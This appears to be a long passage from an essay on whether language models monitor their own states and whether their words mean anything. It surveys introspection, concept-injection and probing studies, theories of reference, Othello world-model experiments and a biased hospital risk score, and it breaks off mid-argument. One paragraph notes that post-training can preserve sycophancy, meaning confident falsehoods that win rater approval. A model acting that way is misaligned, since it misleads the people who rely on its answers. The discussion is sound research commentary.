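Two signals can be related even when the cosine between their probe directions is near zero. If two neurons always fire together, a probe that reads only the first is at right angles to one that reads only the second, yet the two probes always agree. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and tried again to predict stated confidence. The probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. Some overlap remained, since the best-matched combinations of the two sets of directions correlated at up to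 0.40.

The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions changed when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. For this comparison, the researchers subtracted average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases to get the confidence direction, and did the same with incorrect and correct answers to get the accuracy direction. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt, so the activations that went with high confidence resembled those that went with wrong answers.

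Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the network treats the effort of a hard problem as a sign of engagement. Their set-up fits that explanation poorly, because the combined prompt required the rating first and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem must have produced the effect, perhaps through computation that the network does in advance. *Metacognition in LLMs* does cite separate evidence that long written reasoning can improve a model's answers while making the model worse at judging them.

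The researchers also used the accuracy probe to correct the model's ratings. For each question, a program took the probe's estimate of success, looked up how much steering would make the model state that figure on average, and applied that amount while the model gave its rating. On mathematics questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Each final rating was an average of 50 steered ratings, so correcting every query this way would take a lot of computation.

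The steering direction may have little to do with self-assessment. Miao and Ungar found it by adding notes to the prompt, such as an instruction to assume that the model was probably wrong, and comparing runs with high and low ratings, so it could just encode how confident the model was told to sound.

### Whether the model knows or only the probe does

Miao and Ungar's results don't establish their conclusion that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong and that only the readout fails. A patient's blood carries information about her cholesterol, but she doesn't know the level until a laboratory measures it. The probe is like the laboratory's test, since the researchers fitted it to a record of the model's successes and failures that the model never saw.

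The probe may also have detected only the type of question, such as a long geometry problem, and not how reliable the model's answer was. A classifier trained only on the text of each question would show how much of the correlation comes from question type.

The claim would be stronger if researchers showed that the model uses the accuracy signal, which nobody has done. They could test this by steering the model along the accuracy direction towards failure and watching whether it checks its work, tries another method or declines to answer. Miao and Ungar steered only stated confidence. Kumaran's experiment with Gemma 4 came closer, because a single direction affected both the model's reported confidence and its later choice to abstain, but that direction was only loosely related to whether the model's answers were right.

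The gap may be narrower in larger models. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. Miao and Ungar leave open whether their findings hold for models with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Injected concepts

Researchers can test whether a model can report on its own activations at all by planting something in them and asking the model about it. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He computed a direction for a concept such as "bread" and added it to the activations while the model read a prompt. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The prompt was the same whether or not he had injected anything, so the model could not get the answer from the text.

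*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the strongest model both detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context. But even a low rate is informative if the model almost never reports an injection when there was none.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They varied the layer at which they made the injection. At the best layers, among coherent answers, the rates were:

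| | Noticed an injection | Named the concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models detected injections far more often than they correctly named the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. The rest of its wrong answers also tended to be concrete, pleasant things. If Qwen could partly identify the injected concept, its wrong answers should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

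Timing also separated detecting an injection from identifying the concept. Wrong guesses such as "apple" appeared about 12 words into the answer, but right ones could take about 43. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a later layer. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it was. The right guesses come mostly from the injection, which pushes the model to talk about bread whether or not it has recognised anything. The researchers compare this with an influential 1977 account by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour after the fact.

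A simple explanation is that injections make a model answer "yes" more often. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. But at the better settings it reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims, so the bias explains only part of the effect.

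*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, traces the remainder to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B. One set of internal features responds to disturbances in many directions and suppresses a second set, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". The circuit is absent before post-training, when the model reported injections in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared during the stage of post-training that raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair and lowers that of the other. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Post-training therefore seems to create the ability but also suppress much of it.

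An alarm of this kind could in principle serve as doubt, much as a mathematician can sense that a proof has gone wrong before she finds the faulty step. But this circuit responds to a disturbance that a researcher added from outside, and these experiments give no evidence that it becomes active when the model is about to give a wrong answer.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this kind of evidence falls short of introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that a report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a state that represents another of the model's states, for example as a guess. Using its activations isn't enough for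 a model to count as introspecting, because it also uses them to classify a film review as negative, which isn't considered introspection.

An experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues illustrates the first requirement. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed short descriptions of right and wrong actions, and sorted the descriptions into two groups by how far the activations pointed in a chosen direction. They then gave the model labelled examples and had it predict the group of new descriptions. It did better than chance, apparently by using its own activations.

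Singh and colleagues found a simpler explanation. They trained classifiers that saw only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first block processes them. For directions that captured the main variation in the activations, these classifiers did as well as the model or better. Singh and colleagues also retrained a probe for wrongdoing on shuffled labels, so that its direction no longer matched anything meaningful in the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common group.

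They did the same with a study in which models predicted how strongly a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France, would compete with what they had learned in training. On a version of this task with three possible answers, Llama 3 70B had been right 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

One reply is that the shuffled test is too strict, since people can't report on arbitrary combinations of their neurons either. *Metacognition in LLMs* notes that Li Ji-An's team found that the directions a model could report or control filled only a small part of its activation space. A model might have access only to directions that mean something. But those are also the ones a classifier can predict from the text, so this kind of experiment cannot distinguish limited access from no access.

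Injected concepts meet the first requirement. However, every trial in Lindsey's experiment was either normal or steered, so a model that detected only that something was odd would score as well as one that detected interference with its activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced the original pattern, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the prompt included manipulation through text as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

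### What each side can reply

A defender of Lindsey can point out that a prompt about an obsession does put a concept into the network's activations. On this view, a model that reports an injected thought has detected something real but mistaken its source, as people do when they take a remembered idea for a new one. Singh and colleagues concede that a system that genuinely monitors its states could represent them without knowing where they came from. They conclude only that the original test cannot show introspection. They also could not run their version on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

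The circuit in Gemma is good evidence that detection is more than a habit of answering "yes", but it doesn't settle whether the second requirement is met. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be reliable but would have no representation of itself, and the circuit could be an elaborate version of such a rule. They would be more impressed by a state that the model used as information about its own processing, such as to decide how much to hedge. Whether a model has such a state is the most relevant test for the question of doubt.

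Some experiments that train models come closer to establishing privileged access. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose flats, refrigerators and other things on behalf of 100 imaginary people, whose preferences followed random weights that never appeared in the training text. When the model was asked in a new session how heavily it had weighted each attribute, its answers correlated with its actual weights at 0.54. The correlation was 0.10 for a model without that training, so guesswork about ordinary tastes cannot explain the result. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. This is close to the hardest test for imitation, in which the second model has the first one's full record. But the first model could have passed by working out its answer internally and then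 reporting the requested property of that answer, which requires no representation of its own thinking.

Philosophers also dispute whether people meet the strong standard. Peter Carruthers holds that we learn our own attitudes by the same kind of interpretation we apply to other people. Alex Byrne argues that someone asked whether she believes it will rain answers by thinking about the weather, not by looking inward. In line with these views, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) adopts a light definition of introspection that does not require direct access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. If a model reads its own rambling paragraph and infers that its temperature setting is high, the inference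 could count as introspection on the light definition but not on the strict one, because any other model could draw it from the same paragraph.

Doubt does not require privileged access to one's own states. If a doctor remembers misdiagnosing similar rashes and concludes that she may be wrong about this one, she doubts her diagnosis, even though a colleague could have reached the same conclusion from her records. A model that inferred in this way that it might be wrong would meet the second condition, provided that the inference was about its own answer and not only about how hard the question is. Privileged access still makes a practical difference to users, because without it an outside classifier could give the same warning and nobody would need to rely on the model's account of itself.

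### How much of the available information reaches the report

If inference is good enough, it matters how much of a model's evidence about its answers its confidence reflects. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, cannot show this alone because it also depends on how good the model is at the task.

Psychologists deal with this problem through signal detection theory. In a task with two options, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence. The theory assumes that the evidence from positive sentences and the evidence from negative ones form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′:

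d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who calls 84% of the positive sentences positive, and also 16% of the negative ones, has a d′ of about 2.

Suppose two ideal observers base their confidence on all their evidence and have no bias towards either option. If one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 3, their AUROCs will be about 0.66 and 0.90. The second looks much better at judging her own answers, but she only has better evidence. Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the subject's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. A subject with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.3 has an M-ratio of 0.65.

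Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the". M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the confidence ratings used much but not all of the available evidence. AUROC mostly followed d′, and once it ranked two results in the wrong order. Mistral had a lower AUROC on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on sentiment, but a higher M-ratio.

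Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models monitor themselves. A model could get a high M-ratio by giving low confidence ratings to sentences that look ambiguous, because ambiguity also makes its answers unreliable.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate sessions, whether they knew the answers. They applied the formula for d′ to these replies, counting a "yes" as a hit if the model's answer was right and as a false alarm if it was wrong. Unlike meta-d′, this measure does not correct for skill at the task. The two middle columns below are calculated from their published rates.

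| | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

Gemini's replies about whether it knew an answer matched its results most often, in 91% of cases, because it was usually right and nearly always replied "yes". But it also replied "yes" for 88% of the questions it then got wrong.

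Park and colleagues then trained small open models to do better. They made many copies of a model with slight random changes to its parameters, scored each copy on both kinds of question, and moved the original's parameters towards those of the copies that did best. Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02 and Gemma 3 4B from 0.04 to 0.92. In some cases, they first taught the model invented facts without asking it whether it knew them. Training on ordinary trivia then also improved its judgements about which of those facts it knew.

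That is hard to explain if the model had only memorised which real subjects it tends to get wrong. It might have relied on how familiar the invented names seemed, but that familiarity could only have come from what it had recently learned.

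## Whether a model's words and scores are about anything

Park and colleagues trained small models to judge more accurately which invented facts they had learned, even though the names in those facts referred to nothing real. A model can therefore keep track of what it has learned without its words referring to anything. Whether its words ever refer to anything depends on what gives words their meaning, and philosophers have several competing theories about that.

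### Reference, understanding and borrowed meaning

A word refers when it picks something out, as "Everest" picks out a mountain. Whether "Everest is over 8,000 metres high" is true then depends on the mountain and not on the person who says it. Understanding takes more than reference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. What a speaker means is different again. An actor who says "The king is dead" on stage utters a meaningful sentence but isn't telling anyone that a king has died. (Meaning as importance, as in "this job means a lot to her", is a separate matter.)

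Suppose a shopper writes "milk" on a list. The mark is about milk because she and other English speakers use it that way. Her thought that she has run out of milk seems to be about milk without anyone interpreting it. Philosophers say the thought has original meaning and the mark has derived meaning. Nobody denies that a chatbot's text has derived meaning in the weak sense that readers can interpret it. Philosophers disagree about whether the text means something definite before anyone reads it, as a book on a shelf does, and whether some state inside the model has original meaning.

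Daily Philosophy's *Meaning Without Experience* argues that AI systems lack understanding because they manipulate representations but "do not inhabit the world those representations refer to". It therefore accepts that the representations refer to something, and denies only that the systems understand them.

### Arguments from form alone

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that he would not understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules would not either. His reasoning has four steps:

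1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. Understanding a language requires knowing what its symbols are about.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough to provide that knowledge.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle offered the room as support for step 3. Critics answered that he is only one part of the system, much as a neuron is only one part of a Chinese speaker, and that the whole system might understand. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. But this assumes that if he doesn't understand, no system he runs in his head does either, which is what the critics dispute. The example also doesn't settle whether the symbols refer to anything. If one of the notes he passes out contains the Chinese name for Beijing, a reader outside could reasonably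 say that the note is about Beijing.

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, bears more directly on reference. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that each entry leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad concluded that the symbols in a classical AI program have no meaning except what people read into them. He thought perception could connect symbols to things. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes, for example, can recognise a zebra after being told that it is a horse with stripes.

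Language models compute with vectors, whereas the programs Harnad discussed used symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that vectors have the same problem, because connecting them to each other doesn't connect any of them to the world.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had already made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their story, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller argue as follows:

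1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. Text contains only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

The bear example no longer works well as a test, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks, and a chatbot today would give the islander sensible advice. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the conclusion but describe a version that still works better, in which the octopus has to pick out a coconut from several objects. Its skill with the word "coconut" would not help. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could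 understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue against the premise that text contains only form. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail in that shape. In the other, a student called Luke texts it to someone after reading one short, mistaken article. The trail isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is a false claim about Giuseppe Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Kurt Gödel, who proved the result.

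Luke's knowledge can't connect his word to Peano. Saul Kripke and Putnam argued that a word's causal history connects it to what it refers to. Earlier speakers called a certain man "Peano", others picked up the name from them, and the chain leads to the article Luke read. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on Earth and on that planet could believe all the same things about what they call "water", but their words would refer to different liquids.

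A model's training text comes from speakers in such chains, so its "Peano" may refer to Peano for the same reason Luke's does. Lack of contact with the world need not prevent this. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to communicate fluently through it, most people would accept that he could write about Peano.

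It is harder to say whether a model belongs to the speech community or only resembles its members. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has broken the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require a minimal intention of this kind, such as a small child has. They leave open whether models can have it, and whether a model itself refers to anything, as opposed to its words. If their reply works, a model's words mean something definite before anyone reads them, but that meaning comes from the community rather than from the model.

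Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words even have meaning. On their view, words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and models have none. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", what she has in mind determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If a chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly, they hold that there is no fact about what its "bat" means. Readers take it to mean the animal because that makes the sentence relevant and true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning and compare it to reading a sentence in a trail left by ants.

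Their case rests partly on the mistaken claim that a model gives "bat" the same vector whatever the word refers to. This is true only of the embedding layer, because later blocks adjust the vector to the context. Their account of intention also gives their opponents a possible reply. To avoid requiring elaborate thoughts from small children, they say that a speaker intends to communicate something if her thought of it explains what she says, and that she implicitly believes something about a subject if her internal states correspond systematically to the things in it. Researchers can investigate whether a network contains such states.

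Words can also keep a definite meaning by being copied. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson's text means, although the copier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested in 2024 that a model's output gets its meaning in a similar way, because training makes the model sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language with the same sentences and word statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on it would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility.

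However, people on Putnam's two planets could also be alike internally while their words refer to different liquids, so a similar test would count against human speakers. A language with the same statistics but different meanings also probably could not exist. People write "snow is white" more often than "snow is green" because of what snow is like. If the words had other meanings, people would produce the same statistics only if the facts in their world followed a matching pattern or if they constantly said false things.

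### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject a different premise of the octopus argument, that meaning has to be a relation to something outside language. They argue that something is a postage stamp because of its role. People pay for stamps and attach them to letters so that someone will deliver the letters. Stamps could be made of glass, exist only online or, for intelligent ants, consist of a scent, and they would still have that role. Other terms are meaningful without having any referent, such as "perpetual motion machine", since no such machine is possible.

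On this view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its connections to other concepts. The equation F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration, and people use it sensibly without knowing what mass ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn such connections from text because people used their concepts to produce it, just as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. The octopus then has part of the meaning of "coconut", just as people who had never heard of hydrogen had part of the meaning of "water".

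This reply would give a model meaning of its own, because the connections hold between its internal states whether or not anyone reads the output. But connections alone do not fully determine what those states mean. For example, an electronic gate might output a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or". Nothing in the circuit determines which reading is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use a logic gate to argue that structure does not fix meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the more general point that one structure can match countless others, so something else has to determine which of them the model's states are about.

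An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick illustrates what these connections provide and what they lack. The researchers drew small grids out of text characters, gave GPT-3 the names of a few positions or directions, and tested it on others. GPT-3 could extend the pattern even when the grids were rotated. It had evidently learned how north, south, east and west relate to one another, but those relations alone could not have shown it which way was north in a given grid. A few examples were enough to do that.

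### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories about brains to explain what connects internal states to the world. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire, because smoke can't be wrong. Neurons in the visual area V1 carry information about edges in view, and they also have the function of detecting edges, because evolution selected them for it. If one fires when no edge is there, it has misrepresented the scene.

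The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Training on text can satisfy the first condition indirectly, because people wrote the text in response to the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. Post-training is the clearest candidate for meeting the second condition. When developers reward accurate answers, they preserve the internal states that help produce them, and an answer's accuracy depends on the world.

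If this is right, some states inside a chatbot have original meaning, and eyes and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The model CLIP learned only to match images with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states acquired the function of representing anything beyond the data. They have similar doubts about SayCan, in which a language model breaks instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, because the robot's successes and failures never changed the language model. In a later blog post, they note that newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics do learn from data that connects perception, action and success.

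The weak point is what post-training selects for. Human raters reward answers they judge to be accurate. If they prefer a confident falsehood on some subject, training preserves the states that produce it, and the function of those states may be to win approval. Sycophancy fits that description. The case is stronger when the reward depends on running the model's code, because whether the code works doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

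Two commenters on the blog post objected that the account attributes meaning too readily. One pointed out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. The other asked how a model differs from a simple industrial controller, which people also tune so that its internal states guide it successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the comparison, because they claim only that a model's states have content, not that it understands language or has a mind. V1 neurons can likewise represent edges without understanding them. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the content of a model's states may not match any human concept.

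*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It would at least make real error possible. Suppose a state in the model has the function of tracking the capital of Australia. If that state leads the model to output "Sydney", the model is wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on how a reader interprets the output.

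### Meaning as the best interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett start from behaviour instead. On their interpretationist approach, someone means whatever the best interpretation of all her words and actions assigns to her, and the best interpretation makes her mostly right and reasonable. So the chatbot's "bat" means the animal, because no other reading makes sense of the rest of the conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers who settle on the animal are only pretending that the word has a meaning, whereas on the interpretationist view they have found out what it means.

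Dennett also rejects the contrast between original and derived meaning. He describes a drinks machine that accepts US quarters. When it accepts a coin, its internal state means that a quarter has gone in. Someone then chooses the machine for use in Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, and the same state now means that the local coin has gone in. Dennett argues that human thoughts get their content in the same way, from what evolution and learning have used brain states for. On his view, a model could have meaning of its own in the only sense in which anyone does.

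Interpreting a system by its behavior alone may be too generous, though. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the next one. It would behave like a thoughtful person, so we would have to interpret it the same way, yet nothing inside it would connect one answer about bats with another. Block concluded that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, a system's internal workings matter as well as its output.

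### A board inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, provided influential early evidence of what a network can build internally by learning to predict sequences, as language models do with text. Li's team trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. In Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. More than 99% of the moves the network predicted were legal.

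The researchers used probes to read from the network's activations which squares held black discs, white discs or none. They then changed the activations to fit a different board, such as one with a disc's colour flipped. The network's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board, so it was using this representation of the board.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a creature that calls out legal moves while you play a board game. You discover that it has laid out two kinds of seed in a grid that matches your board. If moving a seed changed the creature's next call, you would have good reason to think it was using the seeds to follow the game.

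Li's team had needed complicated probes because simple linear ones did poorly. Neel Nanda and colleagues found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Since the players alternate, a direction in activation space that corresponds to black discs on one turn corresponds to white discs on the next. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" worked well, and the researchers could control the network's moves just by adding simple vectors to its activations.

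Later work has supported the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and had learned very similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

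These experiments count against any argument that a system trained on form can learn nothing about what produced the form. The network also meets much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require for an implicit belief, since its states correspond systematically to squares and discs and help explain its output. But the experiments alone can't show that the states are about Othello. If farmers used the same lists to record which of 64 fields to plant, under rules that exactly matched Othello's, the representation would fit their fields as well as it fits the board.

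Under a causal or functional theory, the states are about Othello because the training data came from Othello games. Piantadosi and Hill could say that the shared structure is all there is to represent. The difference between these views hardly matters for a game, because its rules are nearly everything there is to know about it. It matters more for coconuts, which have a taste and a weight as well as a place in a structure.

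### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether accurate prediction brings a grasp of what lies behind the data. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It did this accurately even for systems it had never seen. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains such orbits by a force between sun and planet,

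F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the true force at each point of an orbit. If it had organised its predictions around Newton's mechanics, it should have needed few examples to get other forces right.

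It got them badly wrong. The best-fitting formula the researchers found for its answers made no physical sense and changed with the set of solar systems they tested, so the network seemed to have learned a collection of shortcuts instead of one law.

They used the same idea to test Othello models. Different orders of play can lead to the same position. The researchers gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. A model that had organised what it learned around the board should give the same label to games that ended in the same position, and often give different labels to games that ended in different ones. A model that always answered 0 would pass the first check but fail the second. The Othello models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards differed.

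This result is compatible with the experiments that altered Othello-GPT's activations. A network can represent the board, use it to find the legal moves, and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues point out that an ordinary probe can find several descriptions of a situation in the activations without revealing which one the network uses. But their own method measures what a network most readily learns next, so a poor result doesn't prove that the relevant information is absent.

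A network's states can be about planets even if the network hasn't learned the right law. Johannes Kepler wrongly believed that something like magnetism from the sun pushed the planets around, but he was still writing about Mars, and he predicted its orbit very well. If Luke can refer to Peano with one false belief, a model could represent planets without representing gravity. The orbit experiment is much better evidence that the model doesn't understand planetary motion than that its states aren't about planets, because someone who understood why planets move as they do could apply that knowledge to a question about forces.

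### What a score is about

With a decision model, it is usually easier to find out what the output is about, because the developer chose a recorded outcome for it to predict. Let x stand for a case's features and Y for the outcome in the training records, called the label. Training pushes the score s(x) towards the average label among similar cases:

s(x) ≈ E[Y | x].

The score is therefore about Y, even if its users care about what Y was supposed to stand for. For example, the hospital's infection-risk model uses records of diagnosed infections, so its score estimates the chance of a diagnosis. Suppose staff on one ward detect every infection, staff on another miss half, and the model's inputs distinguish the wards. Two patients with a true risk of 18%, one in each ward, would get scores of 18% and 9%. With an alarm threshold of 10%, only the first patient's score would set off the alarm.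 Checking calibration against the hospital's records would not reveal the problem, because both scores match the rate of recorded infections.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported a real case of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). US hospitals used a commercial risk score to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The hospital treated the score as a measure of health need, but the developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care.

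The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White ones. The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Sick people who struggle to get treatment cost less than equally sick people who get it easily, so the model gave them lower scores.

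Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps remained. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Changing the label also made a large difference. In models the researchers trained on the same features, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer of the commercial score repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

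The theories of meaning help describe what went wrong. On a functional account, the score was about cost, whatever the hospital called it, because training selected the model's parameters for predicting cost. It was a fairly accurate estimate of cost. The hospital gave the score a second, derived meaning by using it to decide who was sickest, and as a measure of sickness it was often wrong.

This kind of mismatch is harder to find in a language model's words, because they rarely have such an obvious label behind them. Even the better label for the hospital's score was a proxy. The number of chronic conditions came from medical records, and people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

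## Whether a decision can matter to the system that makes it

The hospital score was about the cost of care, but neither the cost nor the patients mattered to the software. Mattering is the second sense of "meaning". A judge's decision can be about a defendant and also matter to the judge. Some philosophers think that a system to which nothing matters cannot judge at all. Others think such a system should not judge people even if it gets every case right.

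### Caring and judgment

The American philosopher John Haugeland argued in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". He was writing about ordinary language. To follow a story about a man who lies about his job at a school reunion, for example, a reader has to see what the man stands to lose. Haugeland thought only a reader whose own life could go well or badly could see this. Today's chatbots explain such stories well, so if he was right, a system can explain a story without understanding it.

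Brian Cantwell Smith takes up Haugeland's phrase in *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Scientific American, but applies it to judgment. He contrasts judgment with "reckoning", by which he means manipulating representations that a system receives as input. Logic programs and neural networks both do this. Judgment also requires checking the representations against the world. If Smith seemed to see his coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, or that someone had jostled his desk, and he would try to find the mistake. His argument has roughly four premises:

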